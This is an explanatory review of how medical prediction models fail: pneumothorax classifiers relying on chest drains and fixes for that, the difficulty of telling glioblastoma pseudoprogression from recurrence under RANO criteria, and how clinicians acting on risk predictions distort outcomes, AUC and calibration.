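*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models that answer written questions about scans, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, detected none of 432 pneumothorax cases from ChestX-ray14. Drains are common in that collection, so these models probably weren't using them as a shortcut.

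### Labelling drains and rebalancing the data

The easiest step is to label drains in the test set. This doesn't improve the model, but it shows how differently the model performs on images with and without drains. The labelling may not need a specialist, since two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the CheXpert drains for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Software can also help find subgroups nobody has thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped pneumothorax images by the model's internal features, and found drains in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many. The same method did not separate the subgroups well in a collection of bone X-rays.

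If the training images are also labelled for drains, developers can sample or weight them so that drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax, and a drain no longer helps to predict the label. This requires enough examples of the two rarer groups, untreated patients with a pneumothorax and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. Developers could instead leave out every image with a drain, as *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did, reporting AUCs above 0.94. That removes the shortcut, but it can discard most of the images that show a pneumothorax, and it leaves the model untested on patients with drains.

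*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) combined rebalancing with other methods. A clinician asked an AI coding agent to build a pneumothorax model that didn't depend on drains. The agent trained a drain detector on a small labelled dataset and used it to label the much larger training set. It then balanced the data and added adversarial training, which penalises a model if its internal features reveal whether a drain is present. A measure of the model's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. AUC on images without drains rose in every patient group tested, for example from 0.70 to 0.90 at a hospital in Nagoya. The agent used these methods together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

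The model also became less suitable for treated patients. Its sensitivity was 68% on images without drains and 55% on images with drains. Its user guide warns that it has not been validated for patients who already have a drain.

Automatic drain labels are a weak point in this work. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images and found a drain in three that software had labelled drain-free. Their labels imply that 46% of the ChestX-ray14 test images without a pneumothorax show a drain, whereas Zhao and colleagues' figures imply about 16%. At least one of these detectors must be badly wrong, so any measure of drain dependence that uses its labels is less reliable.

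### Correcting the scores instead of the model

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the trained model as it is and adjust its scores. Suppose 75% of the training images with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without a drain. A model that is calibrated within each group will give patients with drains much higher scores, even when their lungs look the same. Prevalence calibration rescales both groups as if the disease were equally common in each. If π_g is the prevalence in a patient's group and π* is the shared prevalence, then:

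corrected odds = original odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π_g / (1 − π_g)]

If both groups are given a prevalence of 50%, the score of a patient with a drain falls from 70% to 44%, and the score of a patient without one rises from 40% to 67%, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher. In practice, the researchers fit a separate correction curve for each group, using validation images with known diagnoses and drain labels.

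They tested the correction on data they had deliberately skewed so that drains and pneumothorax usually appeared together. On the hard comparison, between untreated pneumothorax and drains without pneumothorax, the uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.23, so it usually ranked the wrong patient higher. The correction raised the AUC to 0.73. Retraining only the model's final layer on a small balanced dataset, an established rebalancing method, reached 0.45. On the easy comparison, where only the patients with a pneumothorax had drains, the correction lowered the AUC from nearly 1 to 0.73, because the model could no longer use the shortcut.

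For MedSigLIP, a larger pretrained model, the correction raised AUC on the hard comparison from 0.57 to 0.87 and lowered it on the easy one from 0.89 to 0.76. The model should not do better on the hard comparison than on the easy one, so the correction may have overshot. The test set had only 100 images, too few to be sure.

Prevalence calibration also requires the drain status of every new patient. More importantly, it normally preserves patients' ranking within each group, so in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would have the same effect as changing the alarm threshold. It can stop the model from ranking treated patients too high, but it can't help the model detect any pneumothorax it would otherwise miss at every threshold.

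### Teaching the model where to look

Rueckel and colleagues tried to improve recognition of the disease itself by training on images in which people had outlined the pneumothorax. Outlining takes expert time, but developers don't need to know in advance which shortcut to guard against. An early version, with outlines for 47% of its positive examples, had an AUC of 0.77 with drains and 0.60 without. A later version, with outlines for all 3,993 positive examples, reached 0.89 and 0.83. The gap between the two AUCs shrank by nearly two-thirds, but the later version also used images from more hospitals, which may account for some of the improvement.

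Graf and colleagues trained a separate drain detector alongside their pneumothorax model, which combined three components. The pneumothorax model had an AUC of 0.960 with drains and 0.948 without, although only 39 of the test patients had an untreated pneumothorax. A separate detector doesn't prevent the pneumothorax model from using drains. The AUC of one component, which examined small patches of the lung, still dropped from 0.946 to 0.878 when there was no drain. But the detector provides the drain status as a separate output, so developers can choose how to use it.

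### When a drain is legitimate evidence

Whether a model should use a chest drain as evidence depends on the question. If a researcher wants to find everyone in an archive who has had a pneumothorax, a drain is strong evidence, and a model that ignored it would miss patients whose lungs had already recovered. It isn't proof, because doctors also use drains for other problems around the lung.

A drain shows that the patient probably had a pneumothorax recently, but it is weaker evidence that there is air around the lung now, because the treatment may have worked. Within one hospital, using the drain can still make the predicted probability more accurate, and prevalence calibration removes that gain by design. This may be worthwhile if the model will move to a hospital that uses drains differently, or if the doctor already knows about the drain and wants a separate opinion on the lung.

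If the aim is to find cases that staff have missed, a drain should make an alarm less likely. Graf and colleagues used their detector for this purpose, searching 20,000 X-ray studies for images that appeared to show a pneumothorax but had no drain and no mention of the condition in the radiologist's report. The detector flagged 62, and a radiologist confirmed that nine were missed cases. The rule excludes patients with drains because their doctors presumably know about the problem, but it would also overlook a new pneumothorax in the other lung.

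## How can treatment effects be told apart from returning disease?

A chest drain is easy to tell from air around the lung on an X-ray, but after treatment for the brain cancer glioblastoma, even specialists often can't tell treatment effects from returning disease. Patients usually have surgery, then about six weeks of radiotherapy with temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug, and then more temozolomide. Doctors check for regrowth with MRI scans, but the treatment itself can make the tumour look as if it has grown.

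### Brighter scans without tumour growth

Before the scan, the patient receives an injection of a contrast agent. In healthy brain tissue, the blood-brain barrier keeps the agent inside the blood vessels. Tumour vessels leak, so the agent escapes and the tissue appears bright, which radiologists call enhancement. Enhancement therefore shows that vessels are leaking, which is only indirect evidence of cancer. Radiotherapy and temozolomide also damage vessel linings and cause inflammation, so the agent can leak into tissue where no tumour is growing.

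*Post-therapy imaging of adult brain tumours* (Isaac, 2026) defines pseudoprogression after this treatment as new or increasing enhancement in the irradiated area that later stabilises or shrinks without a change of therapy. It usually appears within 12 weeks of radiotherapy, but can take up to six months. Radiation necrosis, the death of brain tissue after radiation has damaged its blood supply, can look the same on a scan, but it usually develops after more than six months and is more likely to persist.

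*Efficacy Endpoint Standardization in Adult Primary CNS Tumor Trials* (Watanabe, Nonaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that pseudoprogression occurs in 10–30% of patients, while *RANO 2.0* (Wen, van den Bent and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure as high as 30–40%. *Modified Criteria for Radiographic Response Assessment in Glioblastoma Clinical Trials* (Ellingson, Wen and Cloughesy, 2017) reports that about half of patients appear to have got worse within a month of finishing chemoradiotherapy, and that about half of those have pseudoprogression. Apparent growth at that point is therefore true progression only about half the time. Apparent growth can also accompany a good response, because tumours with a chemical change called MGMT promoter methylation are both more sensitive to temozolomide and more prone to pseudoprogression.

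Since the definition depends on later scans, nobody can apply it with certainty on the day the enhancement appears. If a doctor switches drugs because of the scan and the bright area then shrinks, it may be impossible to know whether the new drug worked or the area would have shrunk anyway. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a tissue sample doesn't always settle the question.

### What a model can tell from one scan

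Guo and Mirzaei (2025), in *Timepoint-Specific Benchmarking of Deep Learning Models for Glioblastoma Follow-Up MRI*, compared eleven types of deep learning model on scans from 180 patients. The models had to classify patients as having true progression, pseudoprogression or stable disease. The researchers tested them separately on scans taken about three to four weeks after radiotherapy and on scans taken two to three months after. The better models were about 70% to 74% accurate at both times. However, the best AUC, averaged over the three classes, was only 0.57 at the first follow-up and 0.66 at the second.

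Accuracy is misleading here because one class is much larger than the others. At the first follow-up, two of the models had exactly the same accuracy, 72.8%, in every training run. A program would get this score by giving every patient the same answer, if 72.8% of patients belonged to that class. The F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, supports this explanation:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

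A program that always names the largest class has a PPV of 0.728 and a sensitivity of 1 for that class, so its F1 is 0.843. Its F1 for the other two classes is 0, which makes the average 0.281. Both models also scored 0.281, so they had evidently learned to give everyone the same answer, almost certainly "progression". The most accurate model reached 74.5%, less than two percentage points above the 72.8% that comes from always naming the largest class. Its average F1 was 0.44, rising to 0.53 at the second follow-up.

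The labels may explain some of the poor performance. Guo and Mirzaei gave each patient a single label, which was "progression" if true progression occurred at any time. If a patient had pseudoprogression at one month and a real recurrence a year later, a model that correctly recognised the treatment effect on the first scan would be marked wrong. For patients with only one or two follow-up assessments, the researchers used "progression" unless the latest assessment showed pseudoprogression. Taken literally, that rule assigns "progression" even to patients whose latest scan was stable.

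The models also had less information than a radiologist would. Each received one type of scan from one date, with no earlier scan for comparison.

### Do perfusion scans help?

Perfusion MRI estimates how much blood the tissue contains by tracking the contrast agent's first pass through the brain. Growing tumours build new vessels, so a high blood volume suggests progression and a low one suggests a treatment effect. Diffusion MRI measures how freely water moves, and tightly packed tumour cells usually restrict that movement.

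Studies of models that use these scans have reported much better results. Among the 26 earlier studies that Guo and Mirzaei list, Kim and colleagues (2019) reached an AUC of 0.96 by adding perfusion and diffusion to ordinary MRI in 95 patients. Elshafeey and colleagues (2019) reached 0.89 with perfusion scans from 105 patients at several centres. But the largest of the 26 studies had only 131 patients, and a study can use several centres without external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training.

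Guo and Mirzaei mention two models that did well on outside patients, neither of which used perfusion. The model from Ari and colleagues (2022) used contrast-enhanced scans from before treatment. Its reported AUC is 0.915, but Guo and Mirzaei do not say whether that figure comes from the outside patients. The other, CFINet, has a reported AUC of 0.929, from a dataset with only 10 cases of pseudoprogression. Isaac's September 2026 review still describes multicentre validation of AI for this task as limited.

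Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiomics and clinical data predict pseudoprogression after radiotherapy in high-grade glioma*, built a model that combined measurements of the bright area's shape and texture with perfusion, diffusion, a blood count, MGMT status and temozolomide treatment. Its AUC was 0.811 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.93) in 67 patients they had set aside from the same hospital. In their data, patients with pseudoprogression had a higher blood volume and more restricted water movement than the others, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Outside testing matters because a model that learned this reversed pattern might do badly at a hospital where the usual one holds. The temozolomide input also covered treatment at any time after surgery, which could include doses given after the scan that the model was supposed to interpret.

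Perfusion results depend on the patient's treatment. Isaac warns that blood volume can be misleadingly low when a tumour returns in irradiated tissue, and that it may be higher in pseudoprogression after immunotherapy than after chemoradiotherapy. Wen and colleagues consider perfusion and diffusion scans promising but want more validation before including them in formal criteria.

### The rules that clinicians use

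Clinical trials need a consistent way to decide when a tumour has progressed. Since 2010, many have used the Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology (RANO) criteria. Ellingson and colleagues proposed a modified version, mRANO, in 2017, and Wen and colleagues published RANO 2.0 in 2023.

The standard measurement in all three is the longest diameter of the bright area multiplied by the diameter at right angles to it. An increase of 25% over the smallest measurement so far counts as growth. For volume, the threshold is 40%, because a shape whose cross-section grows by 25% grows in volume by about 40% (1.25^1.5 ≈ 1.40). The criteria differ in their baseline scans and in when they require a confirmation scan.

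| | RANO | mRANO | RANO 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline scan | Within 48 hours of surgery | First scan after radiotherapy | 21 to 35 days after radiotherapy |
| Growth within 12 weeks of radiotherapy | Not progression, unless it is outside the irradiated area or a tissue sample shows tumour | Preliminary progression; confirmation scan required | Preliminary progression; confirmation scan required |
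| Growth after 12 weeks | Progression; confirmation scan optional | Preliminary progression; confirmation scan required | Progression; confirmation scan usually optional |

Ramakrishnan, von Reppert and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution and implementation of radiographic response criteria in neuro-oncology*, set out the mRANO procedure step by step:

1. The doctor compares each new scan with the baseline after radiotherapy, or with a later scan if the tumour has shrunk since.
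2. If the tumour has grown by at least 25%, the doctor records preliminary progression, continues treatment if that is safe, and orders another scan at least four weeks later.
3. If the second scan shows a further 25% increase over the first, the doctor confirms progression, stops the treatment and backdates the progression to the first scan.
4. If it doesn't, the doctor records pseudoprogression and continues treatment.

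RANO 2.0 uses nearly the same procedure but generally requires the second scan only during the first 12 weeks after radiotherapy. Wen and colleagues based this limit on a study of 526 newly diagnosed patients, in which confirmation scans helped only in the first three months. Under all three sets of criteria, a clear decline in the patient's condition can count as progression without further growth on a scan.

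### Resetting the baseline

Moving the baseline to a date after treatment removes some of the treatment's effect from the comparison. Let T be the volume of enhancing tumour and E the volume that enhances only because of treatment. A scan shows their sum, M. The change between the baseline b and a later time t is:

M(t) − M(b) = [T(t) − T(b)] + [E(t) − E(b)]

If E is the same on both scans, it cancels out. Suppose a patient has 2 cubic centimetres of tumour after surgery, radiotherapy adds 1 cubic centimetre of leakage, and a later scan shows a bright volume of 3.1 cubic centimetres. The bright volume has grown by 55% since the scan after surgery, which counts as progression, but by 3% since the scan after radiotherapy.

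The method works less well if the treatment effect is still changing. If the tumour grows from 2 to 2.8 cubic centimetres while the leakage shrinks from 1 to 0.2, the total stays at 3, and the scan doesn't show that the tumour has grown by 40%. A later baseline also includes any earlier change, whether pseudoprogression or real growth, so comparisons with that baseline miss it. For this reason, *Treatment-associated imaging changes in newly diagnosed MGMT promoter-methylated glioblastoma undergoing chemoradiation* also compares the first scan after radiotherapy with the one before it.

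There are also practical reasons to use the later baseline. Ellingson and colleagues point out that scans soon after surgery often contain blood and other surgical changes, and that their timing and the patient's steroid dose vary widely. The small tumour remnants on these scans are also hard to outline, as the postoperative segmentation results showed, and a small error in measuring them can produce a large percentage change.

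### Comparing the criteria in Innsbruck

Heugenhauser, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric MRI-based response assessment and prognostic value in newly diagnosed glioblastoma*, applied RANO, RANO 2.0 and mRANO to the same 137 patients, treated in Innsbruck between 2010 and 2022. In one patient, a new lesion appeared more than 12 weeks after radiotherapy. This counted as progression under RANO and RANO 2.0, but only as preliminary progression under mRANO. The tumour volume had shrunk by the next scan, so the earlier change was reclassified as pseudoprogression under mRANO. The patient then remained stable until another lesion appeared on the fifth follow-up scan.

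Across all patients, the choice of criteria changed the median progression-free survival (the time from diagnosis to progression) by more than three months. The hazard ratio in the table compares the death rate of patients whose disease had progressed by eight months with that of patients whose disease had not.

| | RANO | mRANO | RANO 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 7.9 months | 11.3 months | 9.7 months |
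| Correlation with overall survival | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Patients with progression at 8 months | 71 | 42 | 53 |
| Hazard ratio for death after 8 months | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Time to progression correlates more strongly with overall survival under mRANO and RANO 2.0, but some of that advantage may arise because overall survival includes the time to progression. Overall survival is the time to progression plus the time from progression to death. Criteria that declare progression later make the first part a larger share of the total, which tends to raise the correlation even if they are no better at recognising tumour growth. For example, criteria that declared progression only at death would correlate perfectly with overall survival but would be useless for detecting progression in living patients.

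Checking every patient's status on the same date reduces this problem, and the hazard ratios at eight months are almost the same and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The study of 526 patients behind RANO 2.0 also found no difference between RANO and mRANO in how well progression-free survival correlated with overall survival. There is therefore only fairly weak evidence that either newer set of criteria is better at identifying real progression.

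The Innsbruck data also raise doubts about RANO 2.0's 12-week window. Of the 24 patients with pseudoprogression, only 4 showed it within 12 weeks of radiotherapy, and the median was 19.1 weeks. Several of the 24 therefore counted as having progressive disease under RANO 2.0. But the hospital's follow-up scans were about three months apart, and sometimes less regular. A patient with a baseline scan three to five weeks after radiotherapy would have the next one at about 16 to 18 weeks, so pseudoprogression that began in week eight would appear to have begun after the window.

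The study therefore can't establish when pseudoprogression usually starts, but it does show that a 12-week rule has little effect at a hospital that rarely scans patients between the baseline and week 12. The 12-week window is also specific to glioblastoma. In gliomas with an IDH gene mutation, Isaac reports a median onset of roughly 5 to 11 months after radiotherapy and advises doctors to consider pseudoprogression for the first two years.

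### What waiting costs

A second measurement helps because pseudoprogression tends to stabilise or fade, while a tumour tends to keep growing. If the tumour is growing, though, waiting for that measurement keeps the patient on an ineffective treatment for at least another four to eight weeks. Sakata, Fushimi and colleagues (2025), in *RANO 2.0*, cite evidence that recurrent glioblastomas grow by an average of 15% in 20 days. At a constant rate, they would grow by 22% in four weeks and 48% in eight.

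The four-week figure is below the 25% required for confirmation. A doctor who repeated the scan after four weeks would therefore record a tumour growing at the average rate as pseudoprogression, but waiting eight weeks would reveal the growth. Because the criteria require two successive increases, a doctor can confirm progression by volume only once the tumour reaches at least 1.96 times (1.4 × 1.4) its smallest measured volume. Waiting is also less useful for radiation necrosis, which may persist. If the dead area kept enlarging, it could meet the criteria for confirmed progression.

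In the Innsbruck study, median survival after progression was between 8.2 and 13.4 months, depending on the criteria, so eight weeks is a substantial part of the time a patient has left. The harm from waiting depends on what other treatments doctors can offer. Ellingson and colleagues noted in 2017 that no treatment for recurrent glioblastoma had produced a substantial survival benefit, so a late switch would do less harm than in a cancer with a good second treatment. The iRANO criteria for immunotherapy allow an even longer wait. Watanabe and colleagues explain that if a clinically stable patient appears to progress within six months of starting treatment, the confirmation scan comes about three months later.

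Acting too early can deprive a patient of a drug that works and can distort research. If patients with pseudoprogression joined a trial for recurrent glioblastoma, many of their scans would improve on their own, and the new drug would appear to have worked. Wen and colleagues therefore exclude patients who progress within 12 weeks of radiotherapy from such trials, unless the growth is clearly outside the irradiated area or a tissue sample confirms progression.

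## What happens to a risk prediction once clinicians act on it?

A doctor who can't tell a treatment effect from a growing tumour can often find out from another scan. But if a patient survives after intensive care, no later test can show whether they would have survived at home. Risk models learn from outcomes like these, which treatment has changed. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, those predictions also change the outcomes.

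### Why a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the systems, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

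This explanation is the doctors' best guess. They thought people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and reach hospital earlier, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk on the same work. Patients would still do this if hospitals changed their admission policy, so no one can tell from the records exactly how dangerous home treatment would be.

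The rule correctly predicted deaths under existing care and was dangerous only as a guide to who should receive that care. Van Geloven and colleagues trace the mistake to an assumption that patients who were unlikely to die in hospital would also be unlikely to die at home.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, 1,542 of whom had died. It had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared, 0.857, and also linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Correcting the asthma effect would probably lower that AUC, since the asthma patients in the test data did die less often.

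The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have dealt with the asthma pattern, for instance by leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, but they had no way to tell what similar patterns a network contained. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

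Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing their model by either removing the asthma effect or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either way, human judgement replaces the data, which contain little information about how large the effect should be. Removing the asthma effect might not be enough, because other inputs, such as wheezing, partly identify the same patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect that this too was because of earlier or more aggressive care.

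More recent models have the same weakness. British family doctors use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and decide who should take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. Some people may therefore appear to be low-risk because similar people in the data later took the drug the doctor is now considering.

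### More deaths and a higher AUC

A model's own predictions can alter outcomes too, a form of performative prediction that *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls outcome performativity.

Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into two groups of 100, low-risk and high-risk. Under existing care, 20 of the low-risk patients and 50 of the high-risk patients die. For a prediction with only two levels, AUC is (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2. The high-risk group contains 50 of the 70 patients who die and 50 of the 130 who survive, so the AUC is (1 + 0.714 − 0.385) / 2, or 0.66. The table shows what happens if doctors use the prediction to change one group's care.

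| Change in care | Deaths, low-risk group | Deaths, high-risk group | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 70 | 0.66 |
| High-risk group loses a treatment | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| High-risk group gets a better treatment | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Low-risk group loses a treatment | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Low-risk group gets a better treatment | 5 | 50 | 55 | 0.78 |

Withholding treatment from the high-risk group causes 30 more deaths and raises the AUC to 0.80. Giving that group a better treatment prevents 30 deaths and lowers the AUC to 0.50, because the two groups then have the same risk. The AUC also falls to 0.50, for the same reason, if 30 more low-risk patients die, as might have happened if hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma home.

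A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it come true, and self-defeating if acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives hospital readmission models as an example of self-defeating prediction, since a high score can prompt help that keeps the patient out of hospital. More effective help makes the model look less accurate, just as the septic shock alarm seemed wrong whenever treatment worked. Suppose that alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment, and misses 10 others who also would. Its PPV is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. If doctors respond to the alarm and prevent half of the 40 cases, the hospital's records will show a PPV of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%.

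Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often staff follow a model's advice. If staff usually follow it, poor recorded accuracy may be a sign of success, though it can also have other causes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission and death. The model's PPV and other measures worsened between 2016 and 2021, and the researchers link the decline partly to changes in the patients and in how often those outcomes occurred, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic.

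### When a harmful model keeps its AUC

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients without any loss of AUC, and work out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if its use worsens the outcomes of a group of patients. Their setting has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one feature that divides patients into two groups. They make four assumptions:

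- Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, they treat one group and not the other, depending on whether the prediction is above a threshold.
- The two groups make up the same shares of all patients before and after deployment.
- Both outcomes occur in each group, before and after deployment.

Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it, where 1 means survival. Suppose doctors reserve the treatment for the group with the better predicted survival, perhaps because it is scarce or has severe side effects. The model is then certain to be self-fulfilling if, in both groups x:

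P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) ≥ P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x)

The proof requires that the treatment not reduce survival in either group. It works because only one group's care changes. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the worse prognosis loses the treatment and its survival falls. If they used to treat no one, the group with the better prognosis gains the treatment and its survival rises. Either change widens the survival gap between the groups, which raises the AUC.

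The model is harmful if it takes away a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it. This happens when a hospital that used to give everyone a helpful treatment starts to reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. Good performance before deployment doesn't rule out this harm, because neither condition depends on the model's earlier AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, since they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most. Those patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, which makes the model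 look more accurate. Real prognostic scores can be used in a similar way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

If doctors instead give a helpful treatment to the high-risk group, the AUC falls whether the model has helped or harmed patients. It falls if high-risk patients gain the treatment, but also if everyone had the treatment before and low-risk patients lose it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues provide a table for judging a past deployment from the change in AUC, the earlier treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. However, if doctors already know that the treatment helps both groups, they can judge the deployment without the AUC, from whether the model led a group to gain or lose the treatment.

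The theorem shows that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible, but not how common they are. In the researchers' simulations, they appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, where the theorem gives no guarantee either way. In the invented hospital, losing the treatment quadrupled the high-risk patients' odds of death, which is a large effect. If it had only doubled the odds, 67 of them would have died instead of 80, and the AUC would still have risen from 0.66 to 0.74.

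Hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, so their table is a rough guide at best for a hospital where doctors already varied treatment from patient to patient.

### What stable calibration implies

Calibration is more informative than AUC in the invented hospital. If the model predicts a 50% risk of death for every high-risk patient, it is calibrated under existing care. It predicts too few deaths if the group loses its treatment and 80 die, and too many if a better treatment reduces deaths to 20. The direction of the error therefore shows whether the change in treatment harmed or helped patients, provided nothing else has changed.

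Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment under the same kind of policy change, then in each group either doctors did not change the treatment or the change had no effect on the outcome. If 50 of the 100 high-risk patients still die, for example, the new policy has not altered that group's death rate. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

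This conclusion is slightly too strong. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and patients may benefit in other ways. If the cancer centre had identified patients whose survival did not depend on radiotherapy, stopping their treatment would have spared them the side effects without changing the death rate or the model's calibration. The theorem also concerns group averages, so a new treatment that saved ten high-risk patients and killed ten others would leave calibration intact.

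Calibration can also change while AUC stays the same. *Validation is not enough* reports that two deployed clinical systems still ranked patients about as well as they had in validation, although their predicted risks were no longer accurate. The finding doesn't show that treatment was the cause, but it means a hospital that tracks only AUC could miss an important change.

### Self-fulfilling predictions after cardiac arrest

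Van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data. Some of the best hospital data on self-fulfilling predictions are about forecasts made by clinicians. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If doctors expect severe brain damage, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast.

*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied 497 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support for this reason more than 72 hours after the arrest. It matched as many of them as possible with similar patients at hospitals in South Korea and Italy that rarely or never withdrew life support. A good outcome meant being able to manage basic daily activities independently after six months.

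At most one of the 298 patients matched with Korean patients had a good outcome after withdrawal of life support. If the decision to withdraw counts as a prediction of death or severe disability, the prediction was right at least 99.7% of the time. But 55 of the 298 Korean matches, who stayed on life support, had a good outcome, so the same prediction would have been right for only 82% of them. It would have been right for 74% of the 166 Italian matches.

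The doctors probably knew things about their patients that the matching did not capture, so some of this difference may exist because they withdrew support from sicker people. The researchers also matched all eligible patients, including those whose doctors never withdrew support, and found no sign of a large loss of life. In both sets of hospitals, 31–32% had a good outcome. But a comparison across countries could easily miss a smaller loss. If 18% of the 497 patients would have recovered, they would make up only about 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the trials that allowed withdrawal.

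The risk depends heavily on how strong the evidence was. European guidelines list several signs of a poor outcome, such as missing reflexes and certain patterns of brain activity. None of the 202 Korean and Italian matches with two or more of these signs had a good outcome, although a sample this small does not rule out a true recovery rate of nearly 2%. The study detected harm only among patients with at most one sign.

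Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, reached a similar result with 101 patients in Germany who stayed on life support for at least four weeks. Nobody with two or more unfavourable signs in the first two weeks had a good outcome a year later. A single sign was less reliable. Among the 29 tested patients who later did well, doctors found pupil and corneal reflexes missing in 5 during the first week. If doctors had withdrawn support for that sign alone, these patients would have died and the sign would have looked infallible. The study excluded patients whose doctors withdrew support early, so it can't completely rule out the same bias.

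For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients whose prospects had been uncertain and who had died at a US hospital, mostly after doctors limited or withdrew treatment. Three or more experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, and all of the patient's reviewers did in 16%. At least one put it at 10% or more in 14% of cases. The experts knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates. Still, the results suggest that treating all of these deaths as inevitable would make future predictions somewhat too certain.

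Prevented deaths can distort other models too. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations using the records of 130,000 patients. In one, a hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and later trained a second model to predict death. The second model's training data originally contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct alarms led to successful treatment, 185 deaths disappeared from the data. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its false positive rate rose from 37% to 46% at an alarm threshold meant to give 90% sensitivity. Even when only 5% of correct alarms led to successful treatment, the false positive rate rose to 42%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that updating a model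 on patients it helped to treat raises the same problem.

### Estimating the result of each option

Prediction under intervention replaces a patient's risk under current care with a separate risk for each option. These are P(Y₁ = 1 | X) with the treatment and P(Y₀ = 1 | X) without it, where an outcome of 1 now means death. For the pneumonia project, the relevant figure was a patient's risk of death if treated at home.

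Suppose a model's inputs are identical for 1,000 patients, but doctors can see that half have mild disease and half severe. A treatment halves the risk of death in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to patients with severe disease.

| | Mild disease | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 100 | 400 |
| Untreated patients | 400 | 100 |
| Risk of death with treatment | 5% | 20% |
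| Risk of death without treatment | 10% | 40% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 85 (17%) die, compared with 80 (16%) of the 500 untreated patients. A model that uses treatment as an ordinary input would associate it with a slightly higher risk, although treatment halves everyone's risk. A model that ignores treatment would predict a 16.5% risk for every patient, which is neither their risk with treatment nor their risk without it.

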